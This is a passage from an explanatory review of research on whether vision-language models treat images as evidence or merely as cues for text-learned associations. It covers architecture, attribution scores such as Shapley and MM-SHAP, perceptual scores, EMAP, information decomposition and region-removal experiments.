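# Do Vision-Language Models Use Images as Evidence or as Cues for Text?

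## How an image enters a language model, and what "evidence" and "cue" mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Researchers call this last task visual question answering, and much of what they know about how VLMs use images comes from it.

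A VLM is for the most part a language model. Its developers usually start with a network already trained on a very large body of text, then train it to handle images. By then the network has learned a good deal about what things look like. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, give the examples that the US flag has fifty stars and thirteen stripes and that a chicken has two legs, which a model can learn from text alone. This makes a correct answer hard to interpret. If a VLM receives a photograph of a chicken and answers that it has two legs, it may have counted them, or it may have recognized a chicken and recalled that chickens have two legs.

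This worry predates today's models. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, recall an early visual question answering challenge on which a method that ignored the image did very well. That method clearly used no visual evidence, but a VLM that identifies the chicken and recalls the rest is a harder case because it needs a very small amount of information from the image.

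### From pixels to the next word

Most current VLMs combine an image encoder, an adapter and a language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes this pipeline in LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model. The system crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The image encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The encoder can use information from all the patches to compute each vector, so the vector for a patch of a bird's leg may also contain information about the whole bird. The adapter, a small network, then converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The resulting 576 vectors are called visual tokens.

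Text needs fewer processing steps. The system splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. It then places the visual tokens before the text tokens and passes them all to the language model as one row of vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, the patch vectors enter the row "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). But visual tokens don't correspond to words in the way text tokens do. Neo and colleagues point out that the adapter's output has no meaning when decoded through the model's vocabulary, so a photograph of a car need not produce the vector for "car".

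The language model itself is a stack of layers. Every position in the row has a state, which starts as the token's vector and changes at each layer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the change at one position as

h′ = h + a + f

where h is the state coming into the layer, a is what attention brings in, and f is the output of a feed-forward network that works on that position alone. Attention gives each position a set of weights over the positions it may read, and mixes their contents in those proportions. It is the only part of the layer that moves information from one position to another. If an experimenter cuts the attention links between two groups of tokens, nothing can pass directly between them, and a whole family of experiments depends on this fact.

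A mask also prevents every position from reading the positions after it. Text tokens can therefore read the image in front of them, but visual tokens cannot read a question that comes later in the prompt. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) treats this restriction as a limit on performance. When the image comes first, the states at the visual tokens are the same whatever the question is. They may well contain the number of legs, but the model can select that information in response to a question only where text tokens read the image.

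To produce each word of its answer, the model takes the final state of the last token in the row and compares it with every word in its vocabulary. It converts the resulting scores into probabilities and, in the simplest setting, outputs the most probable word. That word joins the row as another text token, and the model repeats the process. For the picture to affect the first word of an answer, its information must therefore reach the last token. It can come straight from the visual tokens, or through the question's tokens, which picked up image information in earlier layers. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, call these the direct pathway and the text-mediated pathway.

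Newer models differ from this description in ways that matter for experiments. In Qwen3-VL, an adapter compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token (Qwen, 2025). The model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the states at the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This design, called DeepStack, means the image enters more than once. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entries determine the answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph and sent the recoloured version through some entries and the original through the others. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the later entries carried the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of answers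 changed when only the input carried the new colour, and none changed when only the later entries did. Erasing the visual tokens only at the input may therefore leave usable image information in the later entries, and in some models the answer depends mostly on those entries.

Attention has changed too. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 18 linear-attention layers and six full-attention layers in a small Qwen3.5 model. Linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier positions instead of comparing positions pair by pair. Information still moves between positions, but the linear-attention layers have no separate link for each pair of tokens that an experimenter could cut.

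Some older studies used a different kind of model. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) examined BERT-style models that received the image as 36 regions from an object detector rather than as a grid of patches. They learned to fill in masked words in a caption, among other tasks, whereas current VLMs write an answer from left to right.

### Ablations and probes

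Studies in this literature often use ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the input or the network and checking whether the prediction changes. Frank and colleagues stress that this test is falsifiable. If a model relies on a piece of input, removing it should make the model's predictions worse, so the hypothesis was wrong if they don't change.

Neo and colleagues tested where LLaVA-1.5 keeps information about an object by replacing the visual tokens at the object's location with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 other images. They used an average rather than zeros because an unfamiliar all-zero token might itself make the model fail. To exclude lucky guesses from the surroundings, they kept only images on which the model named the object correctly and stopped naming it once noise covered the object. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours,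 about 33 of the 576 on average, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the roughly three tokens that had unusually large values, which some researchers had thought might store a summary of the whole image, removed it from only 5%. For this task, at least, the model depends on the patches where the object is.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. For example, an experimenter might collect the states at the visual tokens for a thousand pictures of animals and train a classifier to predict the number of legs from them. If it succeeds on new pictures, those states contain the number of legs in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but the VLM itself may not extract it. Ablations test the model's own behaviour by blocking a route through the network. However, a small effect doesn't show that the blocked route was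 unused before, because the network may have fallen back on another.

### The two hypotheses

A model's language prior is the answer it favours based on learned regularities, regardless of what the particular image shows.

Under the evidence hypothesis, the image gives the model information independent of the text. Visual details move the answer in the right direction while the text stays the same, and they can do so even when the language prior favors a different answer.

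Under the cue hypothesis, the image only selects an association the model has already learned. After that, further visual detail makes no difference.

Vo and colleagues illustrate the cue with the reasoning "I am seeing a chicken, so there must be two legs". The answer depends on whatever in the picture makes the animal look like a chicken, but not on its legs.

The trigger need not be a word in the prompt. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recent VLMs, whose accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5% when an edited picture contradicted the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the questions barely changed accuracy, because the models recognized the parrot in the picture and drew on its usual count.

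The same VLM could use an image as evidence for one question and as a cue for another. For example, it could read a car's colour from the pixels but give the number of wheels from what it learned from text. It therefore makes sense to ask which hypothesis holds for a particular model and kind of question, though even then the image may serve partly as evidence and partly as a cue.

### Three meanings of "independent"

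The word "independent" appears in the evidence hypothesis and in many of the studies that bear on it, with at least three meanings. It can mean that the image adds information the text lacks (added information), that the image's effect does not interact with the text (non-interaction), or that the image's information does not travel through text tokens (separate route).

Added information has a standard formal treatment, partial information decomposition. Take the image V, the text T and the answer Y. The decomposition splits everything that V and T together tell about Y into four parts:

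I(V, T; Y) = R + Uᵥ + Uₜ + S

R is redundant information, which image and text both provide. Uᵥ is information unique to the image, and Uₜ is information unique to the text. S is synergy, the information available only from the two together. In an example from *GeoPID* (2026), the text praises a tidy room while the picture shows a mess, so the mess is unique to the picture. Once the text is known, the image adds Uᵥ + S, though readers tend to overlook S.

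Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the four parts for 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The part unique to vision was consistently small, but images can still matter, because some of their information is useful only in combination with the question. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal in a photograph has needs both the question and the photograph of a bird to answer "two". This information counts as synergy (S), so leaving S out would understate how much the images matter. Synergy was high on two of the four benchmarks, and on those two, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the experimenters removed the image (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74).

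Non-interaction is a stronger and stranger demand. Hessel and Lee define a model as additive if its score for an answer splits into a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends only on the image:

score(t, v) = g(t) + k(v)

Any model that cannot be written in this way is interactive. An additive model scores the image and the question separately, then adds the scores. A picture of an ostrich would therefore add the same amount to the score of "two" whether the question was about legs or wheels. Such a model does poorly at question answering, as Hessel and Lee show. They computed the closest additive approximation to the predictions of LXMERT, a BERT-style model, by running every question in a sample with every picture and averaging. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one standard benchmark and from 60.3% to 41.0% on another. So a VLM whose image is "independent" in the sense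 of non-interaction would perform poorly, and the presence of interaction does not count against the evidence hypothesis.

The separate route concerns location inside the network. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, apply the same four-way split as Xiu and colleagues to two LLaVA models and report that "language-unique" information makes up roughly 82% of the total at the last layer, with synergy below 2%. "Language-unique" here means present at the text positions and absent from the visual ones, not learned from text. Wu and colleagues measure internal states layer by layer, and by the last layer the question's tokens may already contain information from the image. The 82% figure therefore doesn't establish that the models answer from language rather than from the image. Wu and colleagues interpret it to mean that the network has translated visual evidence into the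 states of the question's tokens and reasons with it there.

Xiu and colleagues measure the vectors that enter the language model, where the text side contains only text. The two studies also use different models, tasks and estimators, so their numbers shouldn't be expected to match. Even if those were the same, the studies would measure different things. By default, both average all the tokens on each side into a single vector, which is a coarse summary when the answer depends on a few image patches that show a leg.

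Information that arrives through text tokens can still be independent evidence, as a task from Salazar and colleagues shows. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B simple pictures of two coloured shapes and asked where one shape was in relation to the other. The model answered correctly every time with the picture and 25% of the time without it, the rate expected from guessing among four positions. It also answered correctly for both pictures in pairs that had identically worded questions but different correct answers, so the difference between its answers can only have come from the pictures. Yet by swapping internal states, the researchers established that in this task the information reached the final token through the tokens of the question.

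Added information is the sense closest to what the evidence hypothesis needs, but it is too weak, because a cue also adds information. If the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" and the picture contributes only "ostrich", the model still gains information that was not in the text. The hypothesis requires that the detail in dispute, the legs themselves, make a difference to the answer.

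### A three-legged ostrich

The following example, whose numbers are all invented, illustrates the difference. A model is shown a picture of an ostrich with three legs and asked "How many legs does this animal have?", a question Vo and colleagues actually asked their models about three-legged birds. Suppose that without the image, the model answers four, the usual number for an animal in a question like this.

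A cue-driven model recognises an ostrich in the picture and, from that alone, gives the answer "two" a probability of 0.95 and "three" a probability of 0.05. It doesn't use the legs in the picture, so the probabilities would be the same if the picture showed two legs or five.

An evidence-driven model recognises the ostrich too and begins with the same expectation, which amounts to odds of 19 to 1 for two legs against three. Then it takes the legs into account. Suppose the image is 50 times likelier if the bird has three legs than if it has two. Bayes' rule tells us to divide the odds for "two" by 50:

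19 / 50 = 0.38, and 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 0.28

The probability of "two" ends at 0.28 and that of "three" at 0.72.

When the image is removed, the cue-driven model's answer changes from "two" to "four" and the evidence-driven model's from "three" to "four". Both answers change, so this test shows that each model used the picture, but not whether it used it as evidence or as a cue. Editing the legs is more useful because it affects the two models differently. If only the third leg is removed, and the new picture favours two legs by the same factor of 50, the evidence-driven model's odds for "two" become 950 to 1, and its probability rises from 0.28 to 0.999. The cue-driven model's probability stays at 0.95.

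A model can use the evidence in an edited picture and still answer wrongly. Suppose the evidence-driven model reads legs poorly, so that the three-legged picture shifts its odds by a factor of 5 instead of 50. Its odds for "two" are then 3.8 to 1, a probability of 0.79. This is well below the starting probability of 0.95, but the model still answers "two", as the cue-driven model does. With these starting odds, the answer changes only when the evidence against "two" is stronger than 19 to 1. Experiments that record probabilities can therefore detect a shift that experiments recording only answers will miss.

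In this example, non-interaction holds only as long as the question stays the same. The factor of 50 then applies whatever the starting odds were, and on a logarithmic scale the contributions of the expectation and the legs add. If the question were about the colour of the neck, the third leg should have no effect on the answer. The calculation does not require a separate route, since it is the same whether the factor of 50 reaches the final token directly or through the word "legs".

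The main kinds of test differ in which of these questions they can reach.

| Kind of test | What the experimenter does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | Divides a prediction between image and text by a fixed rule | How much does the prediction owe to each input under that rule? |
| Unaligned image and text | Breaks the match between the words and the picture | Does the effect of the visual activations depend on that match? |
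| Missing or degraded image | Removes or blurs the picture | Does the answer need the picture, and how much of its detail? |
| Counterfactual image | Edits a detail so that the correct answer contradicts the language prior | Can visual detail override the prior? |
| Attention knockout | Blocks one group of tokens from reading another | Can the model still answer without that link? |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on internal states | Is the detail present in those states? |
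| Causal patching | Replaces internal states with those from a run on another picture | Which states carry the information that decides the answer? |
| Long written answers | Tracks the effect of the image from word to word | Does the picture still matter once the answer is under way? |

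## Scores that divide a prediction between image and text

Several methods divide credit for a model's prediction between the text and the image, giving, for example, 85% to the text and 15% to the image. A model whose image share is close to zero is unlikely to be using the image as evidence. But these shares depend on the rule for dividing credit, and any such rule is hard to apply to visual questions because neither the question nor the image is much use alone.

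### Shapley values

The best-known rule is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player gets the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. Here the players are the image and the text, and the payoff can be the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with an accuracy of 0.25 when it receives neither input, 0.50 with the text alone, 0.30 with the image alone and 0.70 with both. If the image joins first, it adds 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. If it joins after the text, it adds 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The same reasoning for the text gives 0.25 and 0.40, so the Shapley values are

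image = (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125

text = (0.25 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.325

Together they make 0.45, the model's whole gain over guessing. The image gets 28% of it and the text 72%.

Separately, however, the image adds only 0.05 and the text only 0.25, for a total of 0.30. The other 0.15 is an interaction that appears only when the model has both inputs, and the Shapley rule gives half of it to each. More than half of the image's 0.125 is therefore interaction, but the final split of 28 to 72 doesn't show this.

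The equal division has a large effect on simple visual questions. For example, a test might pair pictures of a red bird and a blue bird with the questions "Is the bird red?" and "Is the bird blue?", with all four combinations equally common. A model that identifies the colors perfectly gets every answer right. With only the question or only the picture, it is right half the time, the same as guessing. Both Shapley values are 0.25, so the text gets 50% of the credit even though the model needed the picture for every question.

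In tasks like this one, the image can never get more than half. Let c be the accuracy from guessing, and suppose that the picture without a question does no better than c. If the accuracy is t with the text alone and b with both, the image's share is

(b − t) / 2(b − c)

The image's share is at most one half as long as the text alone does no worse than guessing, and it shrinks when the wording partly reveals the answer. We should therefore expect a text share above 50% even from a model that makes careful use of the image.

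### MM-SHAP and the text share of VLM answers

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied a Shapley-based score called MM-SHAP to VLMs that write text. They had introduced it in *MM-SHAP* (2022) for encoder models, including older BERT-style ones. MM-SHAP treats individual text tokens and square image patches as the players, and the payoff is the probability the model gives its own output, whether or not that output is correct.

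Every text token or patch j receives a Shapley value φ(j, t) for each token t of the output. These values differ in size from one output token to the next, so Parcalabescu and Frank first turn them into ratios:

r(j, t) = φ(j, t) / Σᵢ |φ(i, t)|

They average the ratios over the output to get one value φ(j) per input token. Then they add up the absolute values within each modality and report the text's proportion:

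text share = Σ |φ(j)| over text tokens / Σ |φ(j)| over all tokens

Because the score uses absolute values, it measures how far an input moves the output in either direction. If one image patch raises the probability of the answer by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.08, their net effect is 0.02, but they count for 0.18.

The exact calculation would require running the model on every subset of tokens, or 2ⁿ runs for n tokens. Nguyen's (2025) master's thesis, *How do VLMs balance reliance on image and text across languages?*, builds on the same code and approximates the calculation with 2n + 1 random subsets. The program hides a text token by replacing it with whitespace and an image patch by turning it black. It cuts the image into roughly as many patches as there are text tokens, because a modality could otherwise get a larger sum just by having more tokens.

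Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with seven billion parameters each, on 100 examples per dataset. Some datasets ask open-ended questions about photographs, and others ask the model to judge captions. On the VQA benchmark, the text shares were 87% for BakLLaVA, 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 85% for mPLUG-Owl3. The text share for answers was at least 85% for every model on every dataset. It was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers, and the difference was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it.

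Parcalabescu and Frank find it inconsistent that a model relies little on the image when answering but more when explaining its answer. This may be less odd than it looks, because an explanation usually describes the picture, which takes more visual detail than answering "yes". The larger image share also didn't come with better answers. When the models reasoned first, accuracy dropped significantly in three of them and slightly in mPLUG-Owl3.

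Shares of 85% to 97% are far above the 50% in the bird example, and they suggest that the wording affected these models' outputs more than the pixels did. But the wording includes the prompt's instructions and the words that tell the model what to look for. If the program blanks out "red" in "Is the bird red?", even a model that perceives the image perfectly can no longer answer.

The study's own results also make it hard to equate the text share with reliance on a language prior. Parcalabescu and Frank report that text use increased on a balanced version of the GQA benchmark, reaching 90%, 96% and 90% in the three LLaVA-type models. They connect the increase with the stronger linguistic biases of the unbalanced version. But those biases should make text use lower on the balanced version, where a model has less to gain from guessing by the wording.

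In the other result, mPLUG-Owl3 and BakLLaVA had almost the same text share on VQA (85% and 87%). On VALSE, a benchmark of captions and subtly altered captions, both had to decide whether a sentence matched a picture. mPLUG-Owl3 was right 76% of the time, while BakLLaVA rejected every sentence and so scored exactly 50%. *MM-SHAP* reports a text share of 62% on this benchmark for an encoder model, although that model also rejected every correct caption.

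### Accuracy lost by shuffling

*Perceptual Score* (2021) takes accuracy into account. The experimenter shuffles one modality across the examples, so that each question arrives with a picture from some other example, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Dividing the loss by the original accuracy A gives the normalized score:

image score = (A − A with shuffled images) / A

A score of zero means the model does just as well with the wrong pictures. The score can be negative if the modality misleads the model.

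Nguyen computed it for two newer models, with 1,000 examples for each language and type of question. The table gives the English results for one of them, LLaVA-OneVision, as percentages.

| Type of question | Accuracy | Accuracy, shuffled images | Image score | Accuracy, shuffled questions | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 48.7 | 12.6 | 74.1 | 3.4 | 93.0 |
| Choice between two options | 82.1 | 54.3 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 94.5 |
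| Simple yes or no | 83.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 46.4 |

Nguyen concludes that performance depends more on the text than on the image. The text scores are higher in every row, but this may be for a trivial reason: even a score of 94.5% shows little more than that different questions have different answers. In one of the thesis's examples, the original question is whether a person is holding a remote control or a phone. After shuffling, the model gets a question about whether a mug is at the top or the bottom of the image. It answers "bottom", which counts as a mistake because the stored answer is still "remote control". The model would fail here however well it processed the image.

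The image score also has a problem, because it doesn't account for guessing. With the wrong picture, the model can still pick one of the two options in the question and be right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy above guessing was therefore 32.1 points, and shuffling the images removed 27.8 of them, or 87%. The image score of 33.9% understates how much the model relied on the picture. On yes-or-no questions, even a model that is always right with the correct picture would have an image score of only about 50%, because it would still guess about half the answers correctly with the wrong one.

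Shuffling also creates combinations that don't occur in the data. *SHAPE* (2022) shows that the replacement can move the score in opposite directions depending on whether it comes from an example with the same correct answer, and the two effects partly cancel in the average.

Another difficulty arises when image and text carry the same information. The survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that dogs appear on grass. If an experimenter removes the word "dog", the model may recover the answer from the grass, in which case the method underestimates the text's contribution. In an extreme case, accuracy might be 0.25 with neither input and 0.70 with the text, the image or both. Removing either input alone would leave accuracy unchanged, so a score based on the drop in accuracy would give each input zero, while the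 Shapley rule would give each 0.225.

### Why evidence has to interact with the question

Hessel and Lee measure the interaction directly. The additive approximation they computed for LXMERT comes from their method EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). For a set of N examples with texts t and images v, the approximation for example i is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − μ

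where f is the score the model gives to an answer. The first term is the average score for this question over all the pictures, and the second is the average for this picture over all the questions. Both averages include μ, the mean over all N² pairs, so the formula subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller squared error over these pairs. The drop in accuracy from f to f̂ is then the part of the model's performance that depends on the interaction.

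In the two-bird example, let the model's score for "yes" be +1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when it isn't. "Is the bird red?" scores +1 with the red bird and −1 with the blue one, so its average is 0. The red bird scores +1 with that question and −1 with the other, so its average is also 0. Every term in the formula is zero, so the approximation gives no answer, even though the model answers every question correctly. Whether redness supports "yes" depends on the question, and an additive function can't represent that.

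Hessel and Lee checked their method on artificial data in which the label depends on whether two vectors point in broadly the same direction. After the projection, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, which is close to chance. Without the interaction between image and text, LXMERT scored about 41% on both question-answering benchmarks, close to the 44.3% and 41.1% that text-only models reached.

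By contrast, the projection often reduced performance little or not at all on seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. This was true even for models able to use interactions between image and text. A cheerful photograph can make a positive label more likely regardless of the caption, so a small drop under EMAP doesn't mean that a model ignores its images.

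### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition gives the interaction its own term, the synergy S, instead of sharing it out. As Wu and colleagues note, what the image alone tells about the answer is the sum of the redundant part R and the part Uᵥ that is unique to the image:

I(V; Y) = R + Uᵥ

In the bird example, the picture alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so I(V; Y) = 0. None of the parts can be negative, so R and Uᵥ are both zero. The same argument for the text gives Uₜ = 0. But the picture and the question together determine the answer, which is one bit of information, so that whole bit must be synergy. The image therefore provides no unique information about the answer, even though the task is impossible without it.

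This is the exclusive-or case, in which the answer depends on whether two binary inputs match. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a version in which one source holds a bit scrambled by random noise and the other holds the noise, and also finds one bit of synergy. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) uses similar data to test whether an estimator can detect synergy.

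Compressing the result into two shares again removes the benefit. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) tests a metric of this kind on two independent random inputs. The metric assigns about 50% to each input whether the output is their sum or their product. The paper counts this as a success, but the metric can't distinguish inputs that don't interact from inputs whose effects depend entirely on each other.

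Outside such simple cases, this reasoning doesn't determine all four parts, so the decomposition needs a further definition. Xiu and colleagues use a definition based on every joint distribution that preserves the statistical relation between the image and the answer and between the text and the answer. Synergy is the information in the real distribution minus the smallest amount in any of these distributions.

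Nobody can compute this exactly for a large VLM, so Xiu and colleagues adapted BATCH, an existing estimator that trains neural networks to represent the distributions and adjusts them on small batches of data until the preserved relations match. The estimator also needs the model's predictions from one modality alone, which the researchers obtained by replacing all the vectors of the other modality with random noise of the same mean and spread. When a model gave little probability to any of the listed answers, they treated its prediction as uniform so that a low-confidence guess wouldn't count as information.

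The two benchmarks with high synergy were MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which tests for hallucination. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between synergy and accuracy was about 0.75 on both. On Reefknot, another hallucination test, and PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, synergy was lower and the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43. On these two benchmarks, information unique to the text made up a larger share of the total, and accuracy was typically 20 to 30 points lower. Xiu and colleagues infer that models need knowledge on the language side to answer these questions, and that better use of the image can't replace it.

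The InternVL and Qwen-VL models had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian depended more on text-only information. These differences held across both groups of benchmarks. Larger models did not generally rely more on the text. When Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while the model was learning only to translate image vectors into the language model's format, and rose once training on visual instructions began.

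These findings are stronger evidence that images matter than a 15% share is evidence that they don't, because synergy also predicted which models' performance would drop most without the image. However, the decomposition needs a fixed list of possible answers, and the noise only approximates a missing input. It also doesn't consider whether the model's predictions are correct. If a model is shown a three-legged ostrich and answers "two" because ostriches have two legs, the answer still depends on both the picture and the question, so it can count as synergy.

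### Attention shares when only the image has the answer

Text may also dominate because many benchmark questions can be answered without the picture. Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Why context matters in VQA and Reasoning*, tried to remove this possibility by controlling what each input contributes. They wrote 100 examples, each with a yes-or-no question that only the image can answer, and added a text that either supported or contradicted the correct answer without stating it. As a check, they replaced the image with a black one, and accuracy dropped to the level of guessing. Results were similar with random noise or no image.

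They tested three LLaVA models and PaliGemma, and measured each input's share by summing the attention it received across layers and heads. The image always received more attention than the question or the added text. This reverses Parcalabescu and Frank's ranking, although both studies include LLaVA-NeXT models. The studies' different questions may explain part of the disagreement. The measure may explain more, since an image enters a LLaVA model as hundreds of tokens, and their total attention can be large even if each token receives little.

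Amara and colleagues' results show that a large attention share doesn't mean the image determines the answer. With contradictory text, the LLaVA models' accuracy fell to about its level without the image, yet the image still received the most attention. PaliGemma's accuracy fell the least. When the researchers told a LLaVA model to pay more attention to the added text, its accuracy rose with supporting text and fell with contradictory text, but the distribution of attention hardly changed. They found no strong correlation between attention and accuracy.

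### The replacement for a missing input

All the scores except the attention shares compare a model's output with its output on some altered input. The experimenter chooses the alteration, and that choice can change the score. In the first example above, the model's accuracy with the text alone was 0.50. Suppose this was measured by replacing the image with a black one, and that using a random photograph instead misleads the model and lowers its accuracy to 0.40. If the other three accuracies stay the same, the image's Shapley value rises to (0.05 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.175, and its share rises from 28% to 39%, even though the model hasn't changed.

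When Amara and colleagues checked, the choice made little difference, but they replaced whole images and measured only accuracy. MM-SHAP blacks out squares of the image and removes words from the sentence, and the model may never have seen such inputs in training. Some of the change in the model's output could be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Neo and colleagues avoided all-zero tokens in their ablations for the same reason.

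### A cue can earn the same score as evidence

Suppose a dataset contains ordinary photographs of birds and dogs in equal numbers, and the question is always "How many legs does this animal have?" One model counts the legs, while another recognizes the animal and recalls how many legs it usually has. Both models answer every question correctly, and they also give the same answer as each other for every picture after the pictures are shuffled.

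Both models therefore get the same perceptual scores, 50% for the image and zero for the text, because shuffling identical questions changes nothing. EMAP detects no interaction in either model. The decomposition assigns one bit to each model, all of it unique to the image. A model can produce this result, which seems like the best possible evidence of seeing, without using the legs in the image.

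Shapley values for individual patches could distinguish the two models. Blacking out the legs should affect the model that counts them but barely affect the other, as long as the head is visible. MM-SHAP computes these values but adds them up over the whole image before reporting a share.

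## Testing visual activations when image and text are not aligned

MM-SHAP masks single patches to find out which parts of an image matter. Another method is to remove only the part that a phrase in the text describes and measure how much worse the model predicts that phrase. Removing it breaks the match between the phrase and the image, called phrase-region alignment.

Representation alignment is the degree to which a model's internal states for an image resemble its states for text about the same things. A language model trained only on text can work with vectors computed from pixels, even though there is no obvious reason to expect any such resemblance. Several studies have tried to find out what the visual vectors contribute.

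### Removing the region that a phrase describes

Frank and colleagues ran the removal test on five BERT-style models: LXMERT, ViLBERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five were trained on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million captioned pictures. The test used Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs whose caption phrases people have linked to regions of the picture. Its validation set has 1,000 photographs with five captions each, which gave 14,433 pairs of a phrase and the object or objects it describes.

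In one example, the phrase is "girl" and the region shows a tennis player. The researchers masked the phrase, and the model had to predict the missing words from the rest of the caption and the picture. They did this with the picture intact, with the matching region removed and with all regions removed. To remove a region, they replaced its vector with the average over the dataset. They measured the loss in bits:

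loss = −Σ log₂ P(masked word | rest of the caption, picture)

One more bit of loss means that the model gives the correct words half as much probability.

Removing the image region that matches a word such as "girl" made the models' predictions worse, but the effect was small compared with removing the whole picture, which worsened them by up to 25%. This suggests that the models don't rely mainly on the matching region. Removing the whole picture worsened predictions most for ViLBERT and least for VisualBERT.

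For comparison, an ordinary BERT, which uses only text, had a loss of 7.44 bits on the same phrases. Further training on the text of Conceptual Captions, without the pictures, lowered its loss to 5.39 bits. Learning the wording of captions raised the probability of the correct phrase from about 0.6% to 2.4%. The models with pictures generally did better than both text-only models, but when their pictures were removed, they did worse than the BERT trained further on captions. The 25% may therefore partly reflect the unusual input, a picture made up entirely of average regions.

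Leakage is another complication. The object detector's regions overlap, so a box around half the tennis court may also contain the player. Frank and colleagues therefore removed every region that covered at least half of the described object:

overlap = area shared by the region and the object / area of the object

Lowering this threshold removed more of the overlapping regions and made the predictions worse. At low thresholds, the object and the regions overlapping it accounted for more of the total effect than the rest of the picture did. Some of the apparent benefit of the general scene had therefore come from the object itself. However, a low threshold also removes more of the surroundings, so these results only roughly separate the effect of the object from that of the scene.

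Even so, the scene clearly helped. With the player gone, a tennis court still makes "player" or "woman" a better guess than "chef". This is compatible with cueing, because the court prompts words for the people who usually stand on one, and the guess would be the same whoever was there. The damage from removing the matching region also doesn't prove that the model uses the image as evidence. The region may supply only a category, as when an ostrich's shape is enough to prompt "two legs".

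Frank and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, masking a region of the image and having the model predict what kind of object it showed from the rest of the image and the caption. They compared the model's probabilities with the object detector's using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Removing the phrase that described the object increased the divergence by only 0.5–3%, and removing the whole caption increased it by 1–10%. These models relied on the caption to predict masked objects far less than they relied on the image to predict words.

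Frank and colleagues looked for a reason. Changing the training objective, training on pictures first, and hiding more of the overlapping regions during training made no difference. The detector's labels were poor. On 10,159 data points where the phrase contained a noun that was also a detector label, the detector's first choice matched the noun only 38% of the time. A caption with the word "girl" does little to help predict a label that is often wrong. But scoring the models against human labels didn't increase the effect of the caption, so noise in the test can't be the explanation. The researchers suspect that noisy labels during training kept the models from learning to use captions, but they didn't test this by training a model on clean labels.

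The reverse test has no counterpart in a current VLM that places the image before the question, because the visual tokens cannot attend to the text. Removing matching regions carries over more directly. Neo and colleagues did something similar in LLaVA-1.5 when they replaced an object's visual tokens. They found a large effect where Frank and colleagues found a small one, but they kept only pictures in which the surroundings were not enough to name the object, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

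### Connecting pictures to a language model that has never seen one

In 2021, it was not clear that a language model could use images without retraining. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) presented a system called Frozen in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They took a language model with seven billion parameters, trained only on text, and kept its weights fixed while they trained an image encoder from scratch on captioned images from Conceptual Captions. The encoder turned each image into two vectors, which took the place of words at the start of the text. Errors in the predicted captions were passed back through the language model to update the encoder's weights.

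The encoder therefore learned to produce whatever vectors made an unchanged language model write the right caption. This alone makes the cue hypothesis plausible for Frozen, because the training doesn't require the vectors to contain anything that isn't in the caption.

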